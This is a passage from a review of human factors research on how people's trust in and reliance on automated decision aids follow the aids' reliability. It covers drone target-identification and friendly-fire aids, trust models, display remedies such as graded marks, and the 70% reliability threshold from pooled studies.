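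Participants' opinions changed somewhat more than their bids did. Failures on simple diagrams lowered their expectations of how well AI would perform for them more than failures on complex diagrams did (p = 0.036 on a one-sided test, or about 0.07 on a two-sided one). Anthis and colleagues cite two earlier studies with similar results. Papenmeier and colleagues found in 2022 that people thought a predictive model less accurate when its mistakes were on items described as "easy", and Raux and Dreyfuss found a similar effect in 2025. So there is reasonable evidence that errors on easy items lower people's estimates of an AI system, but much less evidence that they make people use it less.

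In an unplanned comparison of participants who had seen five failures, those who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI bid significantly less if the failures were on simple diagrams. Those who followed AI more closely showed no such difference. This fits the idea that familiarity with AI teaches people that different things are difficult for machines than for people.

Two differences between the diagram experiment and target detection could explain the weaker effect. First, participants saw whether the tool had succeeded every time, so errors on complex diagrams were as visible as errors on simple ones. If errors on easy items normally do more harm because people notice more of them, equal visibility should remove much of the difference. Second, participants had no answer of their own to fall back on. They could buy the tool's help or go without the reward, whereas a person looking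 for soldiers can always rely on their own eyes.

The reported bids are also averages over new diagrams of every difficulty, so they can hide differences between bids for simple and complex diagrams. Someone who has watched the tool fail only on simple diagrams should bid less for simple ones and keep bidding high for complex ones. In the 2006 studies, however, distrust learned on easy trials spread to difficult ones. A direct replication would give people an aid like A, tell half of them after every image whether the aid was right, and measure separately how often they accept its marks on easy and hard targets. If those who get the feedback keep accepting the marks on hard targets, people had distrusted the aid mainly because they could not see where it was right.

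## Experiments that follow trust as reliability rises or falls

An operator's trust in an aid should rise and fall with the aid's reliability, which may change when the aircraft reaches harder terrain or after an overnight software update. Several experiments have examined whether trust follows reliability in this way by asking people to rate their trust repeatedly as they work.

### One system that improves and one that gets worse

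In 2024, Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues published an online experiment in which 98 people played geologists testing soil. Each image was a patchwork of blue and orange squares in a ratio of 51 to 49, and the participants had to say which colour was more common. An automated system showed its answer first. The image then appeared for 1.2 seconds, and the participants chose a colour with the system's answer still on the screen.

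Participants each judged 300 images in six blocks of 50. For 53 people, the system was right 50% of the time in the first block and improved by 10 percentage points per block until it was always right. For the other 45, it started at 100% and fell to 50%. Participants knew that each block came from a new location and that the system's accuracy could vary with local conditions, but nobody told them whether it was rising or falling. After every ten images, they rated their trust in the system and their confidence in themselves from 0 to 100. They never learned whether they or the system had been right.

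Trust fell in both groups. In the group whose system got worse, trust rose slightly during the first block, when the system made no errors, and began to fall only after a delay. In the group whose system improved, trust fell steadily and did not recover even in the last block, when the system was error-free. Yet this group's answers became more accurate as the system improved. Practice is unlikely to be the reason, because accuracy fell in the other group, so people with the improving system were probably following its advice at least some of the time.

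Part of the decline in trust may have come from tedium rather than the system's accuracy. In *The Impact Of Automation Reliability And Operator Fatigue On Performance And Reliance* (2016), 131 people spent two hours on a simulated mission with several drones. Their reliance on a decision aid fell over time whether the aid was good or poor, but fell less with the good one. If tedium also lowers trust ratings, it would have lowered them in both of Rittenberg's groups. A third group whose system stayed equally reliable throughout would have shown by how much.

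A second experiment gave 49 new people a system that started at 70% reliability, reached 100% in the fourth block and stayed there. Trust rose over the first four blocks and then levelled off. Both groups with an improving system worked through blocks at 70%, 80%, 90% and 100%. Across these blocks, trust rose in the group that started at 70% but fell in the group that had first worked through blocks at 50% and 60%. Rittenberg and colleagues conclude that a bad start can prevent trust from recovering, and suggest that automation should be about 70% reliable before people begin to use it.

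The comparison is weakened because the researchers recruited the second group separately instead of assigning people to it at random. Oddly, this group also began with less trust than the people whose system was guessing, which left more room for a rise. The 70% figure is also hard to apply to target cues. As with the ship labels, the value of a given percentage depends on how often a guess would be right, and a box placed at random would almost never land on a target.

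Higher trust did not mean that people used the system better, either. The second group's accuracy stayed between 80% and 85% throughout, including the three blocks in which the system was perfect. Every mistake in those blocks meant rejecting correct advice, so people did this on at least 15% of the images, even though they trusted the system more than they had at the start.

### How much each success and failure counts

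Yang, Schemanske and Searle measured trust more finely in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*. They showed 75 people 150 pictures and later tested them on 40 pairs, each with one picture from the set and one new one. For each pair, participants chose the picture they remembered, saw the recommendation of an aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, and chose again. They then learned whether their final choice was right and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100.

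| First choice | Aid's advice | Final choice | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |

The aid's failures changed trust about three times as much as its successes. Trust fell more when bad advice led people to abandon a right answer than when they kept it (p = 0.01), although the aid had made the same error in both cases. The slightly larger drop mentioned earlier, among people who had been right on their own, could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

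Yang and colleagues attribute the effect of the final outcome to outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by its result. That may be right, but the people who followed the bad advice may also have trusted the aid more beforehand and so had more trust to lose. It seems reasonable that correct advice raised trust most when people had been wrong on their own, since that is when they needed the advice.

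Researchers have modelled changes in trust trial by trial since Lee and Moray's 1992 study of a simulated pasteurization plant. Operators rated their trust on a ten-point scale after each of 10 training trials and 50 experimental trials, and a pump failed on trials 26 and 40. The model predicted trust from the previous trial's trust, the plant's output and whether a fault had occurred. Trust rose a little with each good trial and dropped sharply at the two faults.

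Yang's group later developed a model that treats trust as a Beta distribution, a curve that covers the range from 0 to 1. Its average is

expected trust = a / (a + b)

where a grows with each success and b with each failure. Suppose that a is 8 and b is 2, so that trust is 80%. If each event adds 1, a success raises trust to 9/11, or 82%, and a failure lowers it to 8/11, or 73%. The failure has four times the effect, although the model gives both events the same weight. As a and b grow, each new event matters less and trust settles down.

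The stronger effect of failures, which Yang and colleagues call a negativity bias, isn't necessarily a bias, because a failure is more surprising than a success when the aid is usually right. Someone who correctly expects an aid to be right 80% of the time should react four times as strongly to a failure as to a success, and the difference in the participants' reactions was, if anything, smaller than that.

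Participants' final ratings are better evidence of a bias. After 40 trials, trust averaged 57 for the 70% aid, 74 for the 80% aid and 82 for the 90% aid. The model would settle at those levels only if a failure counted about 1.4 to 2 times as much as a success. But this calculation assumes that participants meant their ratings as estimates of the percentage of correct advice, which they may not have.

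The average changes, a gain of about 1.4 points per success and a loss of about 4.2 per failure, also suggest that trust rises only when the aid is right more than 4.2 / (4.2 + 1.4), or 75%, of the time. An earlier experiment by Yu, Conway and colleagues, *User Trust Dynamics*, fits this threshold. Participants completed 30 trials with a perfect system, then blocks at 90%, 80% and 70% accuracy in random order. Their trust declined steadily at 70% but not at 80% or 90%, and failures again affected it more than successes. A companion chapter by Yu, Berkovsky and colleagues, *Do I trust a machine?*, concludes that users correctly perceived the system's accuracy and adjusted their trust to it.

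The colour experiment only partly fits the calculation. As predicted, trust fell within the first block at 70% reliability and rose later. Trust should also have started to rise in the group that began at 50% once the system's reliability passed 75%, but it never rose in that group.

### Recovery after a failure

An early failure can affect people's trust long afterward. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation*, had 88 engineering students use the fault-diagnosis software in the space-capsule task. For half of the students, the software's first diagnosis was wrong. It then gave 5 or 20 correct diagnoses, depending on the group, before a final wrong one.

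In the groups with 20 correct diagnoses, trust dropped sharply after the early failure, recovered slowly, and never reached the level of students who had not seen a failure. A student who has seen one error and 15 correct diagnoses has good reason to expect slightly less of the software than a student who has seen only the 15 correct diagnoses. In the Beta model with the starting values above, trust would be 88% for the first student and 92% for the second. The lasting gap therefore doesn't show that the students gave the failure too much weight.

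The early failure also seems to have helped. Students who had experienced it checked 97.4% of the readings needed to verify a diagnosis, while the others checked 92.0%. When the software failed at the end, 2 of the 44 students with an early failure followed the wrong diagnosis (4.5%), compared with 9 of the 44 without one (20.4%). Only 11 people made this error, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. The number of correct diagnoses in between made no significant difference.

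Use of an aid may recover even when trust ratings don't. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) had 131 people classify 216 images, first alone and then again with advice that supposedly came from an AI. Some classified abstract shapes by rules they had to work out, and others judged whether photographs were real or AI-generated. The advice was right about 90% of the time for three blocks, fell to 75%, 60% and then 45%, and returned to 90% for the last three blocks.

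Participants' sensitivity (d') was about 2.0 in the good phase, fell to about 1.35 in the bad one, and returned to 2.0 afterwards. Better advice would have raised it anyway, but the full return suggests that people followed the advice about as much as before. They also reported using it as much as they had at the start. Their trust ratings barely changed when accuracy fell to 75%, dropped after the blocks at 60% and 45%, and did not clearly recover. The abstract reports that trust rose after the advice got worse, but the results and conclusion both describe a fall, which is also much more plausible.

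In these experiments, as in a software update, the aid's accuracy changes while its appearance stays the same. But users may know that an update has happened, and the new version may fail on different images as well as on fewer. It may draw a box around a tank that the old version always missed, and miss a truck that the old version recognised.

Users who carry their old experience over to the new version will misjudge it. Suppose someone has seen 150 answers from a version that was right 60% of the time and 150 from an update that is right 90% of the time. The average accuracy over all 300 answers is 75%, which is too low for the update. If accuracy had instead fallen from 90% to 60%, the average would still be 75%, which is too high for the update. This could explain why trust fell late in the group whose system got worse. Someone who knows about an update should mostly disregard the earlier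 answers. However, participants in the colour experiment knew that each block brought new conditions, and those with the improving system still didn't regain their trust.

### Drone operators with target aids

Military studies with more realistic tasks have not always found that trust follows reliability. In *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Wilson, Long and colleagues (2022) tested 22 trained US Army drone operators in the Army's simulator. Each operator spent an hour searching a busy civilian area for a high-value target. The operators also tested a target identification system that alerted them to possible armoured personnel carriers, and they had to confirm or reject each alert. Eleven operators used a system with 90% accuracy and 10% false positives, and the other 11 used one with 70% accuracy and 30% false positives.

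Neither of the two trust questionnaires showed a difference between the groups. For one of them, the paper prints a test statistic of 3.0 with a p value of 0.77. These can't both be right, and a statistic of 0.30 would match the p value. On one question, operators with the better system agreed more strongly that they would believe the system over themselves when uncertain. But questionnaires like these contain enough questions that one or two could easily show a difference by chance.

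The experiment was too small to show that reliability had no effect. Wilson and colleagues had planned for 34 operators. With 22, they had a good chance of detecting a difference between the groups only if it was at least about 1.2 standard deviations. The operators may also have had too little evidence to tell the systems apart. If a mission contained ten alerts and the percentages applied to alerts, the more reliable system would have given one false alert and the less reliable one three.

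The paper also reports that reliability affected trust most in the most tired operators, who took part in the evening after duty days of more than 12 hours. But dividing 22 people by system and by three levels of fatigue leaves an average of fewer than four in each group, so this is at most a hypothesis for a larger study to test.

Rogers and Khasawneh (2019), in *Understanding Reliance and Trust in Decision Aids for UAV Target Identification*, found a clearer difference with 30 students and a larger gap in reliability. For 20 minutes, the students searched for red dots in video from several drones, using an aid that caught either 90% or 50% of the dots. They rated their trust every two minutes while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. In the four-drone results, students with the better aid trusted it more and tagged targets more successfully. Those with the worse aid spent more time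 looking at the video, which was sensible because they had to find more targets themselves.

However, the researchers had told the students with the better aid that their drones had new sensors, and those with the worse aid that theirs were old or worn out. The trust ratings could therefore reflect these descriptions as much as the students' experience. Ratings taken before the mission would help to separate the two influences, as would a group told that its sensors were worn out but given the better aid.

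### What trust ratings can show

All of these studies assume that people can rate their trust without changing how they use the aid. Linus Torner tested this assumption at the US Naval Postgraduate School in *The Effect of Intermediate Trust Ratings on Automation Reliance* (2023). In the study, 118 people identified drones in images with the help of decision aids, and Torner varied how often they rated their trust. Ratings during the task made people rely on the aid more and give it higher trust ratings afterwards, but did not change their response times. Torner suggests that such ratings are unsuitable for research that aims to measure trust without affecting it, but might help to calibrate reliance. Greater reliance would improve calibration only if people had been relying on the aid too little.

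Schrills, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning trust in AI research*, found no such effect. Their 149 participants judged patterns of geometric shapes with advice from an AI, and filled in a short or long trust questionnaire before either the first or the second block of images. Neither the timing nor the length changed how often they agreed with the advice or how long they took. The two results are compatible if a single questionnaire does little but frequent ratings keep reminding people to think about the aid. Participants rated their trust 30 times during the task in the colour experiment and 40 times in Yang's. These ratings may have affected behaviour, but they can't easily explain differences between groups, because everyone within each experiment gave them equally often.

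Frequent ratings also have to be short, usually a single question. Wettstein, Wambsganss and colleagues (2025) compared ways of measuring trust while 228 people used a simulated AI for stock-market investments. They concluded in *Measuring Trust Dynamics in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* that only questionnaires were sensitive to changes in trust. That can't be true of every task, since single ratings changed clearly after failures in Yang's experiment. But unchanged single ratings are weak evidence that trust has stayed the same.

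Schrills and colleagues also found very low correlations between trust and dependence, in line with Patton's average for earlier studies. Their participants' dependence instead matched the AI reliability stated in the instructions. Peters and Scharlau found a moderate correlation (0.37) between people's average trust and how often they accepted advice. People with more trust gained more from correct advice (0.38) but lost more from wrong advice (−0.39). So higher trust went with a general readiness to follow the AI, but did not help people follow it at the right times.

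Calibrated trust may not improve performance much. In *Are Well-calibrated Users Effective Users?*, Merritt, Lee and colleagues (2015) gave people an aid whose reliability rose from 80% to 95% in five-point steps for some and fell from 95% to 80% for others. How well people's trust was calibrated was only weakly related to their performance or their detection of the aid's failures. One possible reason is that people who are right less than 80% of the time on their own should usually follow the aid at any of these levels. Calibration should matter more when the aid's reliability crosses the level of accuracy people reach on their own.

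### Learning an aid's reliability without knowing the truth

Yang's participants could work out after every trial whether the aid had been right. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), people learned the correct answer after each of 30 decisions and then rated their trust. An operator searching drone video may never learn what was under a tree, but can still observe how often the aid agrees with their own judgement.

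Suppose that a person working alone is right with probability p, the aid is right with probability r, and their errors are unrelated. On a question with two possible answers, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

rate of agreement = pr + (1 − p)(1 − r)

| Aid's reliability | Agreement if the person is right 60% of the time | Right 80% of the time | Right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
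| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 54% | 62% | 68% |
| 90% | 58% | 74% | 86% |
| 100% | 60% | 80% | 95% |

To a person who is right 60% of the time, even a perfect aid appears to be wrong on four images out of ten, so they can hardly tell it from a useless one. A person who is right 95% of the time can do so easily. Consistent with this, both colour experiments also found that the system's reliability influenced trust more when people had more confidence in themselves. Self-confidence is only a rough guide to ability, but Rittenberg and colleagues similarly suggest that confident people felt better able to assess the system.

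The table also shows that missing feedback can't fully explain why trust never recovered in the group that started at 50%. If these people were right on about 80% of the images on their own, each 10-point improvement in the system would have raised agreement between its answers and theirs by only 6 points, which is within chance variation for a block of 50. But from the first block to the last, agreement should have risen from 50% to 80%, enough for an attentive person to notice. Perhaps they had stopped comparing the two sets of answers.

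People seem to adjust their trust in this way when they can't be sure of the truth. In a study of deepfake detection, *Trust in AI is dynamically updated based on users' expectations*, computational modelling indicated that people revised their trust in an AI as they went along, based on their own expectations. People still don't notice errors they share with the aid, as with the hard targets that aid B missed. Shared errors can even raise trust, because an operator fooled by the same decoy as the software will think the software was right.

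In target search, an operator can learn how often an aid's cues are correct much faster than how often it misses targets. The aid in the earlier example produces about 58 cues for every 1,000 patches, and the operator can check each one by zooming in. To measure the miss rate, the operator needs targets whose positions are known from another source, such as a ground patrol or a complete search by hand. It takes roughly 20 to 25 such targets to distinguish an aid that misses 10% of targets from one that misses 30%. With ten targets per 1,000 patches, the operator would have to search more than 2,000 patches completely to find enough, and repeat the search after every update that might have changed the miss rate.

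## Tests of displays and information meant to correct how people use an aid

Operators learn an aid's reliability slowly, so researchers have tried telling them how reliable it is, changing its marks, giving reasons for its cues, and using eye tracking to catch what they overlook. These methods may help people tell right cues from wrong ones, or they may only make people accept more or fewer cues overall.

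Suppose that 80 of an aid's 100 cues are right, and that an operator accepts 90% of the right cues and 70% of the wrong ones. The operator makes 78 correct decisions, accepting 72 right cues and rejecting 6 wrong ones. A warning that lowers both acceptance rates by 15 percentage points reduces the total to 69, because the operator rejects 12 more right cues but only 3 more wrong ones. A display that lowers only the acceptance of wrong cues, from 70% to 40%, raises the total to 84. The general warning would help only if most of the cues were wrong, or if following a wrong cue did much more harm than rejecting a right one.

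### Telling people how reliable the aid is

One device for preventing friendly fire has a laser on the rifle and a transponder on each friendly soldier's helmet. The laser sends a query, and a working transponder answers it. If the device gets no answer, it shows "unknown", since the person in the sights could be an enemy, a civilian or a friend with a broken transponder.

In 2009, Wang, Jamieson and Hollands reported an experiment with a simulated aid. The 24 participants used aids of different reliability, and the researchers told half the participants how reliable the aids were. They measured reliance by how far each person's criterion for shooting moved from its unaided value, and compared this with the best criterion for that aid. People who knew the reliability adjusted their criterion more appropriately than people who had to work it out for themselves.

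The students who looked for soldiers in the Fort Sill slides also knew how accurate their aid was, but those with accurate aids relied on them no more than those with inaccurate aids did. Each student had only one aid, whereas Wang's participants used more than one and could compare them. An accuracy figure such as 75% may be hard to interpret for someone who has never used an aid that is 90% accurate.

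A stated reliability can't show which "unknown" soldier is a friend, so it can only change how ready people are to shoot. How far they should change depends on the costs. If p is the share of "unknown" targets that are enemies, and shooting a friend is k times as bad as sparing an enemy, the best criterion is

c = ln[k(1 − p)/p] / d'

Suppose p is 80% and the soldier's own d' is 1.5. The table shows what would happen with 100 "unknown" targets, 20 of them friends.

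| | Criterion | Friends shot | Enemies spared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soldier ignores the aid | 0 | 4.5 | 18 |
| Best criterion if both errors are equally bad | −0.9 | 11 | 4 |
| Best criterion if shooting a friend is ten times as bad | +0.6 | 1.7 | 36 |

"Appropriate" reliance therefore means shooting more than twice as many friends if both errors count equally, and fewer than half as many if a friend's life counts ten times as much. Soldiers who know the reliability still need to know which of these weightings to use.

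### Showing reliability cue by cue

A reliability figure is more useful when it changes with the cue. The aid in the earlier example is right 90% of the time in the desert and 30% among pines. An operator who knows only the average of 60% does best by accepting every cue, and is right on 60 out of 100. If the operator sees the figure for each cue, they can accept the desert cues and reject the others, and be right on 80. This still discards 15 real targets among the pines, so taking a second look at those cues would be better than rejecting them outright.

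In 2011, Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson tested ways of displaying the friendly-fire aid's reliability. They showed it as a pie chart or as a mesh that broke up as reliability fell, and placed it either within the identity symbol or separately. People relied on the aid more appropriately when one symbol showed both identity and reliability. They also told enemies from friends better with the mesh than with the pie chart, although in a second experiment, with still scenes shown briefly, this advantage appeared only when reliability was low. Both displays carried the same information, so perhaps the mesh helped because it took less time to read and left more time for looking at the soldier.

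People respond to an aid's stated confidence. In *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, Spain and Bliss (2009) gave 41 people a target detection task and an aid described as an expert or a novice, with a stated confidence of 75%, 50% or 25%. Participants were more willing to comply with the expert aid when its confidence was high. Complying more with high-confidence advice helps if that advice is right more often. The label "expert" applies to all of the aid's advice, so it can only raise compliance with all of it.

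A test with soldiers shows how a confidence display can go wrong. For *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*, Gardony, Whitig and Okano (2024) recruited 36 active-duty US soldiers and analysed data from 29. In virtual reality, a figure in camouflage walked towards the participant from 50 or 75 metres away, and the participant decided whether it was a friend or an enemy. The camouflage was one side's pattern or a blend of both. A box always surrounded the figure, and in some blocks it also showed a threat estimate as a bar or a row of ten dots. The estimate ran from "100% friendly" to "100% enemy", changed ten times a second, and became more accurate and steadier as the figure approached.

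Gardony and colleagues expected the estimate to improve accuracy, but they found little evidence that it changed the overall error rate. It did change which answers were wrong, at least for figures in unblended camouflage:

| | "Enemy" answers that were wrong, near | "Friendly" answers that were wrong, near | "Enemy" answers that were wrong, far | "Friendly" answers that were wrong, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
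| Box only | 10% | 34% | 18% | 38% |
| Box and bar | 10% | 27% | 39% | 39% |
| Box and dots | 5% | 28% | 33% | 37% |

With the box alone, soldiers were cautious about saying "enemy", which Gardony and colleagues attribute to their training in avoiding friendly fire. Adding either estimate removed this caution for distant figures. Gardony and colleagues take this as a sign that soldiers trust the aid more when a target is hard to see. It looks more like harm, because the share of "enemy" answers that were about friends roughly doubled, while "friendly" answers became no more accurate.

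The size of the increase is uncertain. The 95% interval printed for the bar's 39% runs from 1% to 22%, so one of those figures must be wrong, and the intervals for the dots and for the box alone overlap. But the result is plausible because people answered quickly, in 3.3 seconds on average. A figure walking at 2 metres per second covers less than 7 metres in that time, so people were reading the estimate when it was noisiest and when they could see least for themselves.

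### Graded marks in place of boxes

An ordinary box does not show how confident the detector is. If the threshold is 0.5, an object that scores 0.51 gets the same box as one that scores 0.99, and an object that scores 0.49 gets no box. In 2017, Kneusel and Mozer proposed "soft highlighting", which makes each part of an image more or less conspicuous according to the classifier's confidence. In their experiments with artificial and natural images, people searched better with soft highlighting than with hard-edged marks.

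Cunningham, Drew and Wolfe reached a similar conclusion in the same year about marks for medical scans, by testing non-experts on artificial displays. Gardony and colleagues cite that work as evidence that showing uncertainty reduces attentional tunneling.

The aid that scans 1,000 patches for ten targets shows what a box throws away. Suppose that its marks come in three strengths, divided at the strict, original and loose thresholds compared earlier:

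| Mark | Targets | Non-targets | Share of marks that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright | 7 | 8 | 46% |
| Medium | 2 | 42 | 5% |
| Faint | 0.9 | 221 | 0.4% |

With boxes at the original threshold, the bright and medium marks would look the same, and about 15% of them would mark real targets. With graded marks, an operator who checks the bright ones first finds seven of the ten targets in 15 places. A target just below the threshold also gets a faint mark instead of none, so operators should neglect unmarked ground less.

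Grading helps only as far as the detector's confidence reflects its accuracy. A decoy truck that scores 0.95 gets a mark as bright as a real launcher's, and a truck on snow that the detector has not learned to recognise gets no mark. Hundreds of faint marks may also clutter the display, so a designer might prefer to leave out the faintest band.

More selective highlighting can also help. *Eyes on the Mission* (Jei, Demir and Sasangohar, 2026) describes an experiment by Frame and colleagues that compared two aids for viewing military intelligence scenes. One highlighted every person and vehicle. The other highlighted only what mattered most, including less obvious things such as weapons and gas canisters. People identified the essential elements better with the selective aid, although it marked fewer things.

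### Several candidates, or advice to act

An aid that names objects can offer one answer or several. Entin, Entin and Serfaty found in 1996 that a list of three ranked matches gave the best performance when the aid was accurate and the worst when it was inaccurate.

A list may have this effect because people choose from it even when none of the answers is right. Suppose they identify 60% of vehicles without help, and pick the right answer from a list 80% of the time when it is there. If the list contains the right answer for 95% of the images, they score 76%. If it contains the right answer for only half, they score 40%, unless they notice that nothing on the list fits. A single wrong label may be easier to reject than three, since three look like a complete set of possibilities. A "none of these" option might help, though people in the headset experiment with coloured blocks were reluctant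 to choose "not present".

An aid can also recommend an action. In 2002, Galster, Bolia and Parasuraman compared such advice with location cues, using 24 people and aids that were 50%, 70% or 90% reliable. Location cues improved performance at every level. Adding advice to "fire" or "not fire" made performance worse at the lower levels of reliability.

Part of the explanation is that, as with the ship labels, a given accuracy is more useful when a guess would rarely be right. A location cue that is right half the time is valuable, but advice on whether to fire that is right half the time is no better than a coin toss. Advice that is right 70% of the time contains information, but it can still lower the score of someone who would be right more often without it.

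A location cue also tells people where to look but leaves them to decide what they are looking at, whereas advice to fire gives them an answer before they have looked. Location cues still aren't safe, as the wrong arrows in the headset experiments showed, but a designer who can't guarantee high accuracy has good reason to leave out the advice to fire.

### Giving the reason for a cue

Giving a reason for a cue could help people check it by telling them what evidence to look for. Patton, Wickens and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*. They analysed data from 126 people, who each steered a ship among six others. One of the six was hostile and was either approaching the participant's ship or copying its movements. Participants had to find the hostile ship and say which of the two it was doing. About a quarter of all ship movements were random, so a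 single move was weak evidence.

From the sixth move on, an aid highlighted the most suspicious ship in yellow. The aid was right 87% of the time. Half of the participants also saw a line of text that gave the reason, for instance that Ship 2 had copied the participant's movements on 13 of the last 15 moves.

The highlight clearly helped. Accuracy rose by about 25 percentage points to 75%, and people needed about 16 moves instead of 20. But someone who always accepted the highlighted ship, and judged its behaviour as well as the participants did, would have scored about 81%. Adding the reason changed little:

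| | Highlight only | Highlight with a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, from 1 to 7 | 5.03 | 5.49 |
| Highlights accepted when the aid was wrong | 68% | 74% |
| Highlights accepted overall | 86% | 88% |
| Highlights accepted when the aid was right (calculated) | 89% | 90% |

If the aid was right equally often in both groups, the last row follows from the two above it, and the gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong highlights was about 21 points without a reason and 16 points with one. Giving a reason therefore did not visibly help people tell right highlights from wrong ones. Only the difference in trust was significant.

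The test could not precisely estimate the effect on responses to wrong highlights, because the aid made only about two errors per person. The results are compatible with a reason lowering acceptance of wrong highlights by 8 points or raising it by 20, but they make a large improvement unlikely.

Participants evidently read the text at first, since they paused for 2.3 seconds when it appeared, up from 1.7 seconds on the previous move. Patton and colleagues suggest that participants may have been too busy remembering the ships' movements to use it. They also point out that once participants looked at the right ship, they named its behaviour correctly 93% of the time, so the text often repeated what they could already see.

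The text also described only the ship that the aid had chosen. A count of 13 out of 15 is less convincing if another ship has 12. A line giving the second most suspicious ship and its count would show when the choice was close, which is when the aid is most likely to be wrong.

This result is not typical, since the reviews that Patton and colleagues cite found that reasons usually improve joint performance. Explanations can also make people more willing to use an aid. Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*, reprints the abstract of "Black Box Warfare", which reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel and a replica of a targeting aid. Features that explained the aid's recommendations reduced aversion to the algorithm and, according to the abstract, led to more thoughtful evaluation. Less aversion is an improvement only if the recommendations people newly accept are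 sound. At Fort Sill, explaining why the aid might err also raised reliance on aids that didn't warrant it.

### Prompts triggered by eye movements

Jei, Demir and Sasangohar tried to correct people's oversights rather than their beliefs. Their 25 participants, mostly students with military training, commanded a simulated mission in which drones scouted ahead of a convoy. An eye tracker followed their gaze on the main map display. The system showed a message, a change of colour or a blinking box only if they hadn't looked at an important change, such as the loss of a drone, within three seconds.

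Each person did one mission with the prompts and one without. Scores combined the convoy's condition, the time taken and the reporting of late air strikes. They were higher with the prompts (p = 0.013), but only among people whose first mission was without them. Jei and colleagues suggest people may need experience of the task before the prompts help them.

Ordinary practice explains this just as well. Practice adds to the benefit of the prompts for people who had them second, and offsets it for people who had them first, because they were more practised by the time they flew the mission without prompts. If practice and prompts were each worth ten points, people who had the prompts second would improve by 20 points and those who had them first wouldn't change, even though the prompts helped everyone equally. The average over both orders is therefore the fairer estimate, and it favours the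 prompts.

Most participants (88%) said they hadn't noticed the prompts, but in interviews some described using the messages to reassign drones. They may have taken the messages for an ordinary part of the display without realising that their own gaze had triggered them.

The simulation generated the important events, so the system always had an accurate record of when they happened. The experiment did not test what happens when the system gives a false prompt or misses an event. In target search, a detector would have to identify the events, and its errors would cause errors in the prompts. Relying on gaze adds further errors, because the system would count a target as seen even if the person looked straight at it without recognising it.

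A second experiment, reported in *Attention Dynamics and Adaptive Decision Support in C5ISR* (Jei, Armstrong and Sasangohar, 2026), compared visual prompts with prompts that added a beep and a spoken message, which can reach someone facing another screen. Among 35 participants, the added sound was associated with scores about 8.8 points higher on a 100-point scale (p = 0.049). The researchers chose their statistical model by adding and removing predictors, which tends to make p values too small, so the benefit of sound needs confirmation. All participants received prompts, and the prompts again came from the simulation's own record of events.

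### Practising with errors and judging first

Seeing an aid fail can make people check it more, as with the students who met an early failure in the space-capsule task. In a 2008 experiment, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey included failures in the training. Their 24 participants used fault-diagnosis software in a simulated plant, and those who had seen it fail in training checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly, though still not completely.

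This may not carry over to target search. In the capsule task, a student who opened the right readings could see that the diagnosis was wrong, but an operator can study a blurred truck for a long time and still take it for a launcher. Training for target search would probably have to show people what the detector's typical mistakes look like, not just that it makes mistakes.

People could also judge the image before they see the cue, so that they can treat a disagreement as a warning. Suppose a person is right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no question, the aid is right 90% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. They agree on 74% of the images, and the aid is right on 97% of those. On the other 26%, the aid is right only 69% of the time. The person can then save the second look for the disagreements, where it is most likely to expose an error.

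People who must judge before a location cue appears have to do the whole search themselves, which removes the time the cue was meant to save. Judging first therefore suits labels better than location cues. The sonar experiment at Dalhousie University collected first answers in this way but had no group that saw the advice immediately. Patton and colleagues used a milder version, withholding the highlight for five moves, partly to encourage people to gather their own evidence. People still accepted 71% of the wrong highlights, but no group saw the highlight from the start, so it is unclear whether the delay helped.

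Using the highlight didn't improve people's own skill either. When Patton and colleagues removed it for the last two trials, participants did worse than they had before using it.

### Which remedies separate right cues from wrong ones

Remedies can improve discrimination when they give people information about the particular cue. Graded marks have the best support, followed by the combined reliability symbol, although the experiments on both used simplified scenes. Having people judge before they see a label should help in the same way, but the support for this is more arithmetic than experimental. Stating a single reliability for an aid raises or lowers how much people depend on it, which is useful when they switch aids.

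The reasons given for highlighted ships raised trust but did not help people spot the wrong highlights. The soldiers' threat estimate, which did concern the particular target, made them more willing to call distant figures enemies but no more accurate. Information about each cue is therefore not enough if that information is unreliable when people decide. Prompts triggered by gaze affect what people notice, but their effect on discrimination is unknown because they have not been tested with wrong prompts.

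## Pooled results and benchmarks for aided performance

In 2007, Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon pooled published experiments and estimated that people do better without an aid when its reliability is below about 70%.

### Where the 70% figure comes from

Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) describe Wickens and Dixon's method in *Separation Management*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Wickens and Dixon chose studies in which people could see all the raw evidence, knew that the aid made errors, and also worked without it. Rein and colleagues count 16 such studies, with 35 comparisons between aided and unaided work. Wickens and Dixon scored a comparison +1 if people did significantly better with the aid, −1 if they did significantly worse, and 0 otherwise. A few comparisons, in studies that tested several levels of reliability, scored +2 or −2. Wickens and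 Dixon then fitted a straight line relating the scores to the aid's reliability, meaning the share of all cases it judged correctly. The line crossed zero at 70% reliability, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%.

These scores depend partly on sample size, because a large study can make a trivial difference significant and a small one can miss a serious difference. Rein and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with effect sizes, which divide the difference between aided and unaided performance by the standard deviation. They used 34 comparisons from 12 studies and obtained

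effect size = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64

This line crosses zero at 65% reliability, but the 95% interval runs from 39% to 72%. The interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treated the 34 comparisons as independent although one study supplied six of them. Reliability explains only 24% of the variation in effect size.

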